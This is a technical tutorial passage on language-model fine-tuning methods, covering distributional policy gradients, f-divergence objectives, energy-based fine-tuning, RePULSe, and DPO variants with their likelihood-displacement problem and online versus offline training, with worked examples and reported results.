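REINFORCE and DPG give different updates as soon as the policy changes. Suppose training has reached 0.05 for A, 0.90 for B, 0.04 for C and 0.01 for D. REINFORCE still gives B and C the same reward, and because the policy samples B far more often, the average update raises B's logit about 22 times as fast as C's. The DPG weights are now 0.25/0.90 = 0.28 for B and 0.10/0.04 = 2.5 for C. After subtracting a baseline of Z = 0.35, B's multiplier is negative and C's is strongly positive, so the update moves probability from the overused correct answer to the underused one. DPG's average update reaches zero when B has probability 0.714 and C has 0.286, which are their proportions in the target.

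It is tempting to define R_θ(y) = P(y)/π_θ(y) and call DPG a reward maximiser with an unusual reward. Korbak and colleagues show why this is wrong. If the reward depends on the parameters, the gradient of its average has two parts:

∇E_π[R_θ] = E_π[∇R_θ(y)] + E_π[R_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]

An ordinary reward does not depend on θ, so the first part is zero and only the REINFORCE update remains. In DPG, the reward P(y)/π_θ(y) does depend on θ. Its gradient is −(P(y)/π_θ(y)) ∇log π_θ(y), so the two parts cancel exactly. They cancel because the average of R_θ is Σ π_θ(y) P(y)/π_θ(y) = Z for every policy that gives each response some probability, which leaves nothing to maximise. DPG uses only the second part, which moves the policy towards the target.

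The KL-penalised reward r(y) − β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) also depends on θ, but the extra gradient term this adds, −β E_π[∇log π_θ(y)], is zero by the same argument that justifies baselines. REINFORCE therefore follows the true gradient of the penalised objective.

### A separate sampling model

In its simplest form, DPG had difficulty converging. Parshakova and colleagues suspected that the constantly changing sampling distribution was partly to blame, so they drew the samples from a second model, q, and kept it fixed for a while. The weight becomes P(y)/q(y), and the average update still points towards the target:

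E_q[(P(y)/q(y)) ∇log π_θ(y)] = Σ P(y) ∇log π_θ(y)

They replaced q with the policy when the policy had become better at predicting held-out data. Khalifa and colleagues had no such data, because a designer's target comes without examples. Their version, KL-adaptive DPG, compares both models with the target itself. With the baseline that Korbak and colleagues later added, it works as follows:

1. Copy the pretrained model twice, once as the policy π_θ and once as the sampling model q.
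2. Draw a batch of responses from q and compute P(y), q(y) and π_θ(y) for each.
3. Estimate Z as the average of P(y)/q(y), and combine this with the estimates from earlier batches.
4. Multiply the gradient of each log π_θ(y) by P(y)/q(y) − Z π_θ(y)/q(y), and update the policy.
5. Estimate KL(p, π_θ) and KL(p, q) from the same samples. If the policy is closer to the target, copy it into q. Otherwise keep the old q.
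6. Return to step 2.

The estimate in step 5 relies on the identity

KL(p, π) = −log Z + (1/Z) E_q[(P(y)/q(y)) log(P(y)/π(y))]

which holds for any π, including q itself.

Replacing q matters most for rare events. In one of Korbak and colleagues' tasks, every text had to contain the word "WikiLeaks", which appeared in about one in 100,000 of the original model's outputs. At 512 samples per batch, about one batch in 200 from that model would contain a useful example. Once the policy produces the word more often, replacing q with the policy makes useful examples more common in later batches.

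The baseline in step 4 is Z multiplied by an importance weight, since the samples come from q. It does not change the average update, because E_q[Z (π_θ(y)/q(y)) ∇log π_θ(y)] = Z Σ ∇π_θ(y) = 0. With the baseline subtracted, the multiplier equals Z (p(y) − π_θ(y))/q(y), so the update makes a response more probable if the policy gives it less probability than the target does, and less probable if the policy gives it more. When the policy matches the target, every multiplier is zero and the updates stop. Without the baseline, all the multipliers would still be positive at that point, and random sampling would keep changing the policy. Z does not depend on θ, so estimates of it from the whole of training can be pooled, whereas the average reward in ordinary reinforcement learning changes with every update.

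Korbak and colleagues tested the baseline in 2022 on ten tasks, using the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and texts of 40 tokens. Six tasks required every text to meet a condition, such as containing a given word or having a positive tone. The other four set target proportions, and two of these also included a condition that every text had to meet. The baseline improved constraint satisfaction on seven tasks. The share of texts with the word "amazing" rose from 65% to 69%, but the share about politics fell from 58% to 49%. In the results table, the forward KL from the target fell on nine tasks and rose from 0.24 to 0.87 for biographies about sport, although according to the caption it fell on all ten. Most of the gains in constraint satisfaction were small, and the team reported no error bars, so some may be noise.

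The baseline's benefit was clearest with small batches. On the "amazing" task, training with the baseline reached a 50% success rate after a million samples with batches of 256 and after four million with batches of 2,048. Without the baseline, training with batches of 256 never reached 50%. The team also measured gradient variance directly on two tasks, with three random seeds each, and found it lower with the baseline.

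Neither version of DPG satisfied the absolute conditions as often as reinforcement learning did. REINFORCE reached 100% on all six, mostly by producing text that repeated the same words. The KL-penalised method of Ziegler and colleagues reached 82% on "amazing" and 100% on science and politics, but its outputs were less varied and its training was less stable. DPG with a baseline reached only 54% on science and 49% on politics, against a target of 100%.

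### Other divergences

DPG lowers the forward KL, and KL-penalised reinforcement learning lowers the reverse KL. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) showed that both belong to a larger family. Take any convex function f with f(1) = 0 and define the divergence as the average of f(π_θ(y)/p(y)) over samples from the target. Differentiating Σ p f(π_θ/p) gives Σ f′(π_θ/p) ∇π_θ, and therefore

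∇D_f = E_π[f′(π_θ(y)/p(y)) ∇log π_θ(y)]

The samples again come from the policy, and −f′(π_θ(y)/p(y)) replaces the reward. Go and colleagues call this a pseudo-reward and the method f-DPG. With f(t) = −log t, the pseudo-reward is p(y)/π_θ(y), which is the DPG weight. With f(t) = t log t, it is log(p(y)/π_θ(y)) minus a constant. For a tilted target, this is the usual penalised reward divided by β, up to an additive constant.

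They also tried the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The table gives the pseudo-reward for responses whose target probability is 100, 10, 0.1 and 0 times their current probability. Constants that work as baselines are adjusted so that a response gets zero when its current probability equals its target.

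| Divergence | p/π = 100 | p/π = 10 | p/π = 0.1 | p/π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 99 | 9 | −0.9 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | 4.6 | 2.3 | −2.3 | −∞ |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 3.9 | 1.7 | −0.6 | −0.69 |

With the forward KL, a single response that the policy underuses can dominate a batch. With the reverse KL, the largest pseudo-rewards in magnitude are penalties for responses that the target almost rules out, and it cannot be used with a filtered target. The total variation pseudo-reward does not depend on the size of the error, so it jumps between 0.5 and −0.5 even when the policy is almost right. Only the Jensen–Shannon pseudo-reward grows slowly in one direction and has a limit in the other.

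In experiments on thirteen tasks, mostly with the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, no divergence was best on every task. The reverse KL generally gave the highest constraint satisfaction and the least variety, while the forward KL gave the opposite. Jensen–Shannon was a good compromise on every task where the team compared the two. Total variation did badly when the original model was already close to the target, as one would expect from the table.

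Most surprisingly, when the text had to contain a particular word, training on the forward KL ended with a higher forward KL than training on any of the alternatives the team could apply. The network's limited capacity cannot explain this, because training on the forward KL still did worse when the policy had the same architecture as the target. Larger batches reduced the noise but did not close the gap. The noisy weights are the likely cause, and they may also explain why Khalifa and colleagues fell so far short of the proportions they were aiming for. The four methods ranked in broadly the same order as the model grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which is still small by present standards.

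### Matching the features of whole completions

DPG needs a score P(y) for every sample. Developers who have example completions but no reward usually use supervised fine-tuning. This never shows the model its own mistakes, although the model has to continue from them in use. *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, by Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), proposes energy-based fine-tuning, which trains on the model's own continuations and compares whole continuations with whole examples.

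A frozen copy of the starting model reads each completion and turns it into a long vector of features φ(y), taken from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. The loss is the squared distance between the average features of the policy's samples, m, and the features of the example completion y*. Applying the REINFORCE derivation to this loss gives each sampled completion y the reward

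r(y) = 2φ(y)·φ(y*) − 2φ(y)·m

The first term rewards similarity to the example. The second penalises similarity to the policy's other samples, which keeps the policy from producing the same safe completion every time. As in DPG, the reward depends on the policy, and training does not maximise the average reward. Maximising it would bring m to half of φ(y*), while the loss is lowest when m equals φ(y*).

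In the simplest case, each completion is a single token and its feature vector only records which token it is. Averaged over the data, the reward is then 2(p(y) − π_θ(y)), where p is the distribution of the data. This has the same sign as the DPG multiplier with a baseline, but it stays bounded because it doesn't involve dividing by a small probability. Jelassi and colleagues did not use a KL penalty in their experiments, but they prove that adding one would make the optimum a tilted version of the reference model, with the features in the exponent. Khalifa and colleagues used the same form for proportions, but here the required averages come from the data, separately for each prompt.

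The main comparison used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, trained on 100,000 programming questions with solutions. "RLVR" stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and here the model receives a reward for passing all the unit tests. The cross-entropy is the supervised loss on held-out data, so lower is better.

| Method | Correct, most probable answer | Correct in at least one of 16 tries | Cross-entropy |
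|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| RLVR | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

Energy-based fine-tuning roughly matched RLVR without running any tests. It also beat supervised fine-tuning on the supervised loss. This is partly because the method can include that loss as a small extra term, but the cross-entropy fell to about 0.25 even without it. On raw code, which has no tests, the method raised the share of correct answers to 54.8%, compared with 50.4% for supervised fine-tuning.

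RLVR was still ahead on some measures. After a first round of supervised training, it solved 52.9% of the problems with one random sample, compared with 50.8% for energy-based fine-tuning. In translation, it did better on BLEU, the word-overlap score that served as its reward, but worse on COMET, a learned measure of quality.

Energy-based fine-tuning sampled only eight tokens at a time, but it also improved feature matching for much longer completions. A 7-billion-parameter feature network gave similar results, and one with random weights was only modestly worse. Rescaling the features so that a few directions didn't dominate mattered more than the choice of network. Jelassi and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each update takes longer than in supervised fine-tuning because the model has to generate text.

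### Lowering the probability of rare, bad outputs

Sampling from the policy is a weak way to remove rare failures. Training directly lowers a response's probability only when that response is sampled, which happens less often as training succeeds. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a reward six points below all the others. In a policy with one logit per response, the average REINFORCE update to its logit is about −6 × 0.0001 = −0.0006, and it shrinks as the response becomes rarer. Yet even at 1 in 10,000, a chatbot that answers a billion questions would give the harmful response about 100,000 times.

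Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, use a target distribution to find such responses. Their target is a tilt of the current policy towards low reward:

σ(y|x) ∝ π_θ(y|x) exp(−κ r(x, y))

where κ sets the strength of the tilt. At κ = 2, the harmful response in the example has 94% of the target's probability. A second language model learns to sample from σ by reducing the forward KL, which suits the purpose because a mode-covering model should find many kinds of failure instead of one. Importance weights correct for the remaining difference between this model and σ.

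Each training step then combines two updates. One is ordinary RLOO on samples from the policy. The other, scaled by a coefficient α, lowers the policy's log-probability of samples from the second model, which is supervised fine-tuning in reverse. In the example, this adds about −0.94α to the update of the harmful response's logit, so even with a small α, its effect is much larger than the −0.0006 from RLOO.

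Zhao and colleagues tested the idea in a small experiment. DistilGPT2, a compressed GPT-2, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let them calculate the total probability of completions with words from a list of mostly swear words. RLOO and PPO lowered this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. The new method, RePULSe, kept lowering it and ended with a far lower probability than either, with almost the same average reward.

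The larger experiments used models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, responses of up to 20 and 100 tokens, and 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. All methods used the same KL penalty in each setting, with β = 0.2 for the smaller model and β = 2 for the larger. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between the penalised reward and the share of bad outputs, particularly when that share was already low. It also appeared to resist an automated attack that appends a string of optimised tokens to the prompt, though that test covered only ten prompts. An output counted as bad if the reward model used in training scored it below a threshold. On inspection, most of these outputs were plainly bad, but neither the training nor the measurement would catch harmful text that the reward model scores too highly.

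RePULSe needs about twice as much computation per step, so in these comparisons it made half as many updates to the policy as the other methods. Fewer updates were enough because the penalties were strong and training had nearly converged. With weaker penalties, RePULSe fell well behind methods that made twice as many updates. A better starting model could also make the search harder, because the second model starts as a copy of it and would rarely produce failures to learn from. If the search succeeds, the developer also has to keep the second model secure, because it has been trained to produce the outputs that the policy should avoid.

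## Fitting the model to pairs of preferred and rejected answers

Training on the model's own samples requires constant text generation and, when the reward comes from human preferences, a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids both by fitting the policy to a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers with an ordinary classification loss. It has the same tilted target as reward maximisation with a KL penalty.

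### Deriving the loss

The formula for the tilted target turns a reward into a policy. Rafailov and colleagues ran it in the other direction. Taking the logarithm of p*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(p*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is too large a sum to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the reward difference that the Bradley–Terry formula uses:

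r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(p*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(p*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

In the four-response example with β = 1, the tilted target raises the probability of B from 0.25 to 0.424 and lowers that of A from 0.60 to 0.375. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 0.53 for B and −0.47 for A. The true rewards are 1 and 0, so both logarithms are too low by log Z = 0.47, but their difference is exactly 1, the same as the difference between the true rewards.

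The last step puts the policy in place of p* and fits it by maximum likelihood, just as a developer would fit a reward model. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

The quantity β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is called the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, implicit rewards can express any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so leaving out the reward model loses nothing in principle. Each training step needs only four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference model.

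Gradient descent on this loss moves the weights in the direction

β w [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

where w is σ of the rejected answer's implicit reward minus the preferred answer's. The update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down with equal force. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and w is 0.5. If the policy ranks a pair the wrong way round by two points, w is 0.88, and if it ranks the pair correctly by two points, w is 0.12. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

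### IPO, KTO and SimPO

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows. If every labeller prefers the same answer, no finite gap is large enough, however large β is. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, sets a limit. Let h be the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. IPO's loss is

(h − 1/(2β))²

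With β = 0.1, if all labellers prefer y_w, the best value of h is 5 under IPO and infinite under DPO. If 90% prefer y_w and the rest prefer y_l, the best value is 4 under IPO and 22 under DPO.

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) does not need pairs. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) summarises KTO as using a set of desirable responses and a set of undesirable ones, with an objective based on prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses. KTO suits a developer who has only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer.

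SimPO removes the reference model, so training needs less memory. Its implicit reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and its loss pushes the preferred answer's reward above the rejected answer's by a margin that the developer sets. β no longer measures the strength of a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

### How the preferred answer can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. Suppose β = 0.1 and training takes the preferred answer's log-ratio to −5 and the rejected answer's to −25. The implicit rewards are then −0.5 and −2.5, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the preferred answer is about 150 times less probable than before. Log-ratios of 10 and −10 would give the same loss.

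Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is common. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that the preferred answers in their datasets lost probability in all their experiments, most clearly when training used only fixed pairs.

When the answers in the data lose probability, other answers gain it, and the DPO loss does not determine which ones. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a policy minimises the DPO loss, scaling down its probabilities for all the answers in the data by a common factor and spreading the remainder over other answers in any way gives another minimiser. In the four-response example, suppose the data compares only A and B. The tilted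 target gives them 0.375 and 0.424. A policy that gives them 0.0375 and 0.0424, and gives the unacceptable answer D the remaining 0.92, has the same DPO loss as the target. It would score worse than the target under the KL-penalised objective, because that objective's penalty covers every response.

### Similarity between the two answers

Kim and colleagues' result shows that displacement is possible, but not why gradient descent would cause it. Displacement would not occur in a policy with a separate logit for each answer. Each step would raise the preferred answer's logit, lower the rejected answer's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred answer would always gain probability. In a real network, all answers share the same weights, so a step can also change the other answers' logits.

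Razin and colleagues studied the simplest case, training on one prompt with two one-word answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Some displacement is harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the notable gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

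This happens because the network computes each word's logit as the inner product of a vector for the text so far and a vector for the word. Training on a pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose the vectors have one dimension, running from disagreement to agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is +1, so training moves the text's vector towards agreement. A step of 0.1 changes the logits by +0.1 for "Yes", −0.1 for "No" and −0.2 for "Never". The logit for "No" rises relative to the logit for "Never", as intended, but the logit for "Yes" rises relative to both.

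For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the same analysis. They add up the network's internal vectors over each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two public datasets by score and trained models on separate subsets of 512 pairs. Preferred answers lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subsets. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these losses.

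The effect can undo safety training. The team had two chat models each write two answers to every prompt in an unsafe set. They marked refusals as preferred and trained each model on its own pairs with DPO. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers had been refusals, so most of the data resembled the choice between "No" and "Never".

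Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity raised the refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but keeping more lowered the rates, so most of the dataset was counterproductive. Similarity tended to be high when both answers refused or both complied, so a developer could probably get some of the benefit by keeping only pairs in which one answer refused and the other complied.

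### Holding the pair's total probability steady

Im and colleagues attribute displacement to the cancellation of Z(x). In their example, a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the only training pair prefers B to A. DPO may lower the probabilities of both A and B, which raises the probability of C even though the data contains no information about C. A language model's probabilities always add up to one, but the loss has no term that fixes how much of that total A and B should keep.

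Their remedy, N-DPO, adds such a term. It penalises the squared logarithm of the ratio between the pair's combined probability under the policy and under the reference model, using length-adjusted probabilities. In the example, the policy can still learn the preference by moving A to 0.3 and B to 0.4, which leaves C at 0.3.

An older remedy adds a likelihood term, the supervised loss on the preferred answer. DPOP, a related method, adds a term that counteracts falls in the preferred answer's probability. Im and colleagues compared all of these on three models trained on the same preference dataset. In each cell of the table, the first number is the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a set of everyday instructions. The second is the average change, in percentage points, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

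| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.2 / 0 | 18.8 / 0 | 4.5 / 0 |
| DPO | 23.7 / −2.8 | 21.7 / −3.2 | 9.0 / −1.6 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 / −1.0 | 25.0 / +3.0 | 9.9 / +0.7 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 20.1 / +3.9 | 4.1 / +0.5 | 2.7 / −4.9 |
| DPOP | 18.2 / +0.8 | 15.9 / +1.4 | 4.4 / +1.3 |

N-DPO has the highest win rate for all three models and beats DPO on the other tests. Its gain over DPO for Llama is about 15% in relative terms, although the paper's text reports more than 20%. The same term helps SimPO less consistently. It slightly lowers the win rate for Mistral and Llama, and for OLMo it raises the win rate but lowers the average on the other tests by 4.1 points.

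The likelihood term gave poor win rates, and Llama trained with it ended far below its starting point. The term may have taught the model to imitate answers worse than its own. Razin and colleagues had more success with it. It prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering the pairs raised refusals further. The term keeps the preferred answer probable, but the quality of that answer limits how much the term can help.

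Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens account for much of the displacement. After DPO training of Llama, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. A single token with a log-ratio of −10 makes the whole response about 22,000 times less probable, even if the probabilities of the other tokens barely change. This helps explain why models often improve under DPO while the preferred answers become less probable.

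### Changing the divergence in the penalty

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the cause in the KL penalty. Let t = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) and replace the penalty with the average of f(t) over responses from the reference model. The KL penalty is the case f(t) = t log t. The same derivation as before then gives the loss

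−log σ(β f′(t_w) − β f′(t_l))

where t_w and t_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected answers. The derivation works only if the best policy gives every response some probability. For well-behaved functions, this means that f′(t) must go to minus infinity as t approaches zero, which it does for the KL penalty.

Pipano and colleagues add the condition that f must have its minimum at t = 1 or higher to resist displacement. The KL penalty fails this condition because t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. The loss stays the same if the penalty covers only the answers in the data. Under this partial penalty, t log t is negative between 0 and 1, so the policy gets a bonus for cutting an answer in the data to 37% of its reference probability, and it can move the freed probability to other answers without penalty. The team proves that the best policy under the partial penalty gives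 every answer in the data at most 37% of its reference probability, as long as some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward.

The proof shows that the loss permits this outcome, but not that training must reach it, because the full penalty leads to the same loss. A function must also meet the condition to prevent displacement, but meeting it does not guarantee prevention.

The team's choice, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at t = 1. It amounts to DPO with β divided by t. If the preferred answer falls to a tenth of its original probability, its effective β becomes ten times as large, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference model. Since f′(t) = (log t)/t peaks at t = e, the loss does not favour making a preferred answer more than 2.7 times as probable as it was.

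They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model. DPO's win rate was 51.8% after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%. Preferred answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the answers that became less probable in the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training, but neither method clearly improved on the starting model. The win rates come from one model and one dataset, with settings chosen for DPO.

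### Fixed pairs or fresh samples

All these remedies keep the training data fixed or remove some of it. Online DPO instead keeps replacing the pairs during training. The current policy generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model or an automatic check ranks them, and the best and worst become the next training pair. Training on a fixed set of pairs is called offline.

New samples from the policy show where the probability has gone. The policy that moved 92% of its probability to D would produce D in almost every answer. A batch of 25 answers would include B about two-thirds of the time. A reward model that ranked B above D would then supply the comparison missing from the original data.

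It is still surprising that this helps when the reward model learns from the same pairs as offline DPO, because sampling from the policy cannot create new information about what people prefer. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under idealised conditions, the two methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards.

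Tang and colleagues found that online training generally produced better answers than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model. They compared the two on four preference datasets, using the IPO loss for both, and the best result from online training was higher on every dataset. The policies had 770 million parameters, and a model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human labellers.

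Swamy and colleagues found the same gap with DPO on summarisation. They used the same starting model, preference data and settings for online and offline training, and ranked 25 fresh answers per prompt to form each online pair. A second pass of offline training did not close the gap. Online training improved even a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

One explanation is coverage, meaning how well the pairs represent the answers the policy might give. Swamy and colleagues credit *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) with proving that offline methods such as DPO need better coverage than online ones, because offline methods without it cannot keep the policy close to the reference model. The policy that favours D is an example of this problem.

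Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, showed that fresh samples are most useful when the policy has to change a lot from its starting point. The original data then provides little information about the answers the policy produces. In one artificial task, the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the reference model rarely wrote. Sampling more often from the current policy made training faster and the results better. In another, the reward favoured answers of average length, and sampling more often made little difference.

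The team also found that offline training generally works better when it lowers the probability of rejected answers, as DPO and IPO do, than when it only raises the probability of good ones. Combining this with fresh samples brought further gains. Lowering the probability of rejected answers makes displacement possible, but it is also part of why DPO is effective.

Coverage cannot fully explain the gap between online and offline training. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This gave the offline policy the same coverage as the online one, but it improved little on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, from a public chatbot comparison site, it nearly matched the online policy. Light shuffling did no harm, so the pairs need to be recent but not perfectly up to date. Pairs written by a much better policy did not help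 much either, but pairs from a model close to the starting policy did. Swamy and colleagues found that giving DPO an explicit KL penalty, computed on fresh samples, narrows the gap but does not close it.

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging answers is easier to learn than writing them. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the pairs, and online training then searches only among policies that do well by that rule. Offline training has to find a good policy directly, among many more candidates. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the policy's size. They also found that a separate reward model predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward. Their experiments used only summarisation, and their explanation gives no reason to expect a gap between online and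 offline training on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

Tang and colleagues' results suggest that, even within a single policy, judging answers well does not imply writing them well. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better answers. A low DPO loss on a fixed dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model has improved.

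### Semi-online training and current use

Fully online training requires the policy to keep generating new answers during training, which DPO was meant to avoid. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a compromise in which the model that generates the answers receives the policy's latest weights only every few updates. Between these refreshes, many machines can generate answers in parallel without waiting for the trainer.

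They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained separate models for mathematics and for everyday instructions. An automatic check scored the mathematics answers, and a learned reward model scored the responses to everyday instructions. The offline pairs came from the starting model. Math500 is a set of competition problems, and the other two columns give AI judges' scores, one for everyday instructions and one for harder ones.

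| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 updates | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics problems, refreshing the weights every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update. The differences between the online and semi-online methods were within the margin of error, while offline DPO was clearly worse. Fresh samples bring new information here because the check compares each one with a known correct answer. On instruction-following tasks, training was unstable when the weights were refreshed every 100 updates. Refreshing them every 10 updates closed most of the gap on AlpacaEval but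 only about 40% of it on Arena-Hard. The learned reward was also higher for longer answers, which may have inflated some of these scores.

Adding a likelihood term did not help in the mathematics runs. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the preferred answers' log-probabilities not falling much even without the term. Online DPO performed about as well as GRPO while training on only two answers per prompt, which takes less memory. The weakness of offline DPO therefore seems to come more from its fixed pairs than from its loss.

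Developers of open models have used pair-based training both on its own and as one stage among several. Tulu 3 applied DPO after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, whereas DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO even for its preference rewards. In July 2026, Im and colleagues described DPO as a common way to fine-tune language models and wrote that developers continue to use such methods successfully. But the examples they cite, Llama 3 and OLMo, date from 2024, so we can't tell from them how many open models released in 2026 were still trained with DPO.

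## Conditioning on the prompt and estimating its normalising constant

DPO doesn't need to compute the normalising constant Z(x), because it is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels. Methods that learn from single answers often do have to account for it. Z(x) differs from prompt to prompt, and a wrong value can give some prompts too much weight or push all the answers to a prompt up or down together.

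### One target per prompt

Each prompt has its own target distribution, and the model has to fit all these targets with a single set of weights. Training therefore minimises an average over prompts. With the forward KL, the loss is

L(θ) = E_x[KL(p(·|x), π_θ(·|x))]

where x comes from the developer's mix of training prompts. The mix does not change any of the targets. If the network could match every target exactly, any mix that included all the prompts would lead to the same model. In practice, training stops early and prompts compete for the same weights, so the mix decides where the model improves most.

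Suppose 90% of the prompts call for kilometres and 10% for miles, but the model does not detect the words that distinguish them. It gives both kinds of prompt the same distribution, and the loss is lowest when that distribution is the weighted average of the two targets. The model then answers in kilometres 90% of the time, whatever the user wanted. If both kinds of prompt were equally common, it would do so 50% of the time.

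Developers usually mask the prompt tokens, which multiplies the loss on each one by zero. The log-probability of a prompt and its answer together is log π_θ(x) + log π_θ(y|x), and masking removes the first term. The gradient still passes through the network's computations on the prompt tokens. Without a mask, a 900-token article with a 100-token summary would contribute nine prompt terms for every answer term, and the model would mostly learn to write articles. In reinforcement learning, the policy gradient applies only to tokens that the policy sampled, which excludes the prompt. DPO's loss would be the same without a mask, because both answers follow the same prompt and its log-probability cancels.

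### Dividing by an estimate of Z(x)

The distributional policy gradient (DPG) leaves out the factor 1/Z, which is harmless for a single prompt. With many prompts, the omission changes how much each prompt counts, because the average update for prompt x is

E_π[(P(x, y)/π_θ(y|x)) ∇log π_θ(y|x)] = Z(x) Σ_y p(y|x) ∇log π_θ(y|x)

With the filtered target, Z(x) is the reference model's pass rate. A prompt with a 35% pass rate would count 35 times as much as one with a 1% pass rate, so training would concentrate on prompts the model already handles well.

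*Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) corrected this with conditional DPG. Its program draws 32 prompts at a time and samples 32 or 64 responses to each. It estimates Z(x) by averaging P(x, y)/π_θ(y|x) over a prompt's responses, then divides that prompt's weights by the estimate.

The correction is incomplete for very hard prompts. If the pass rate is 0.6%, a first batch of 32 contains no acceptable responses 82% of the time, and the prompt then contributes nothing. On average, such a prompt counts about 18% as much as one with a pass rate of 35%. Without the division, it would count only 1.7% as much.

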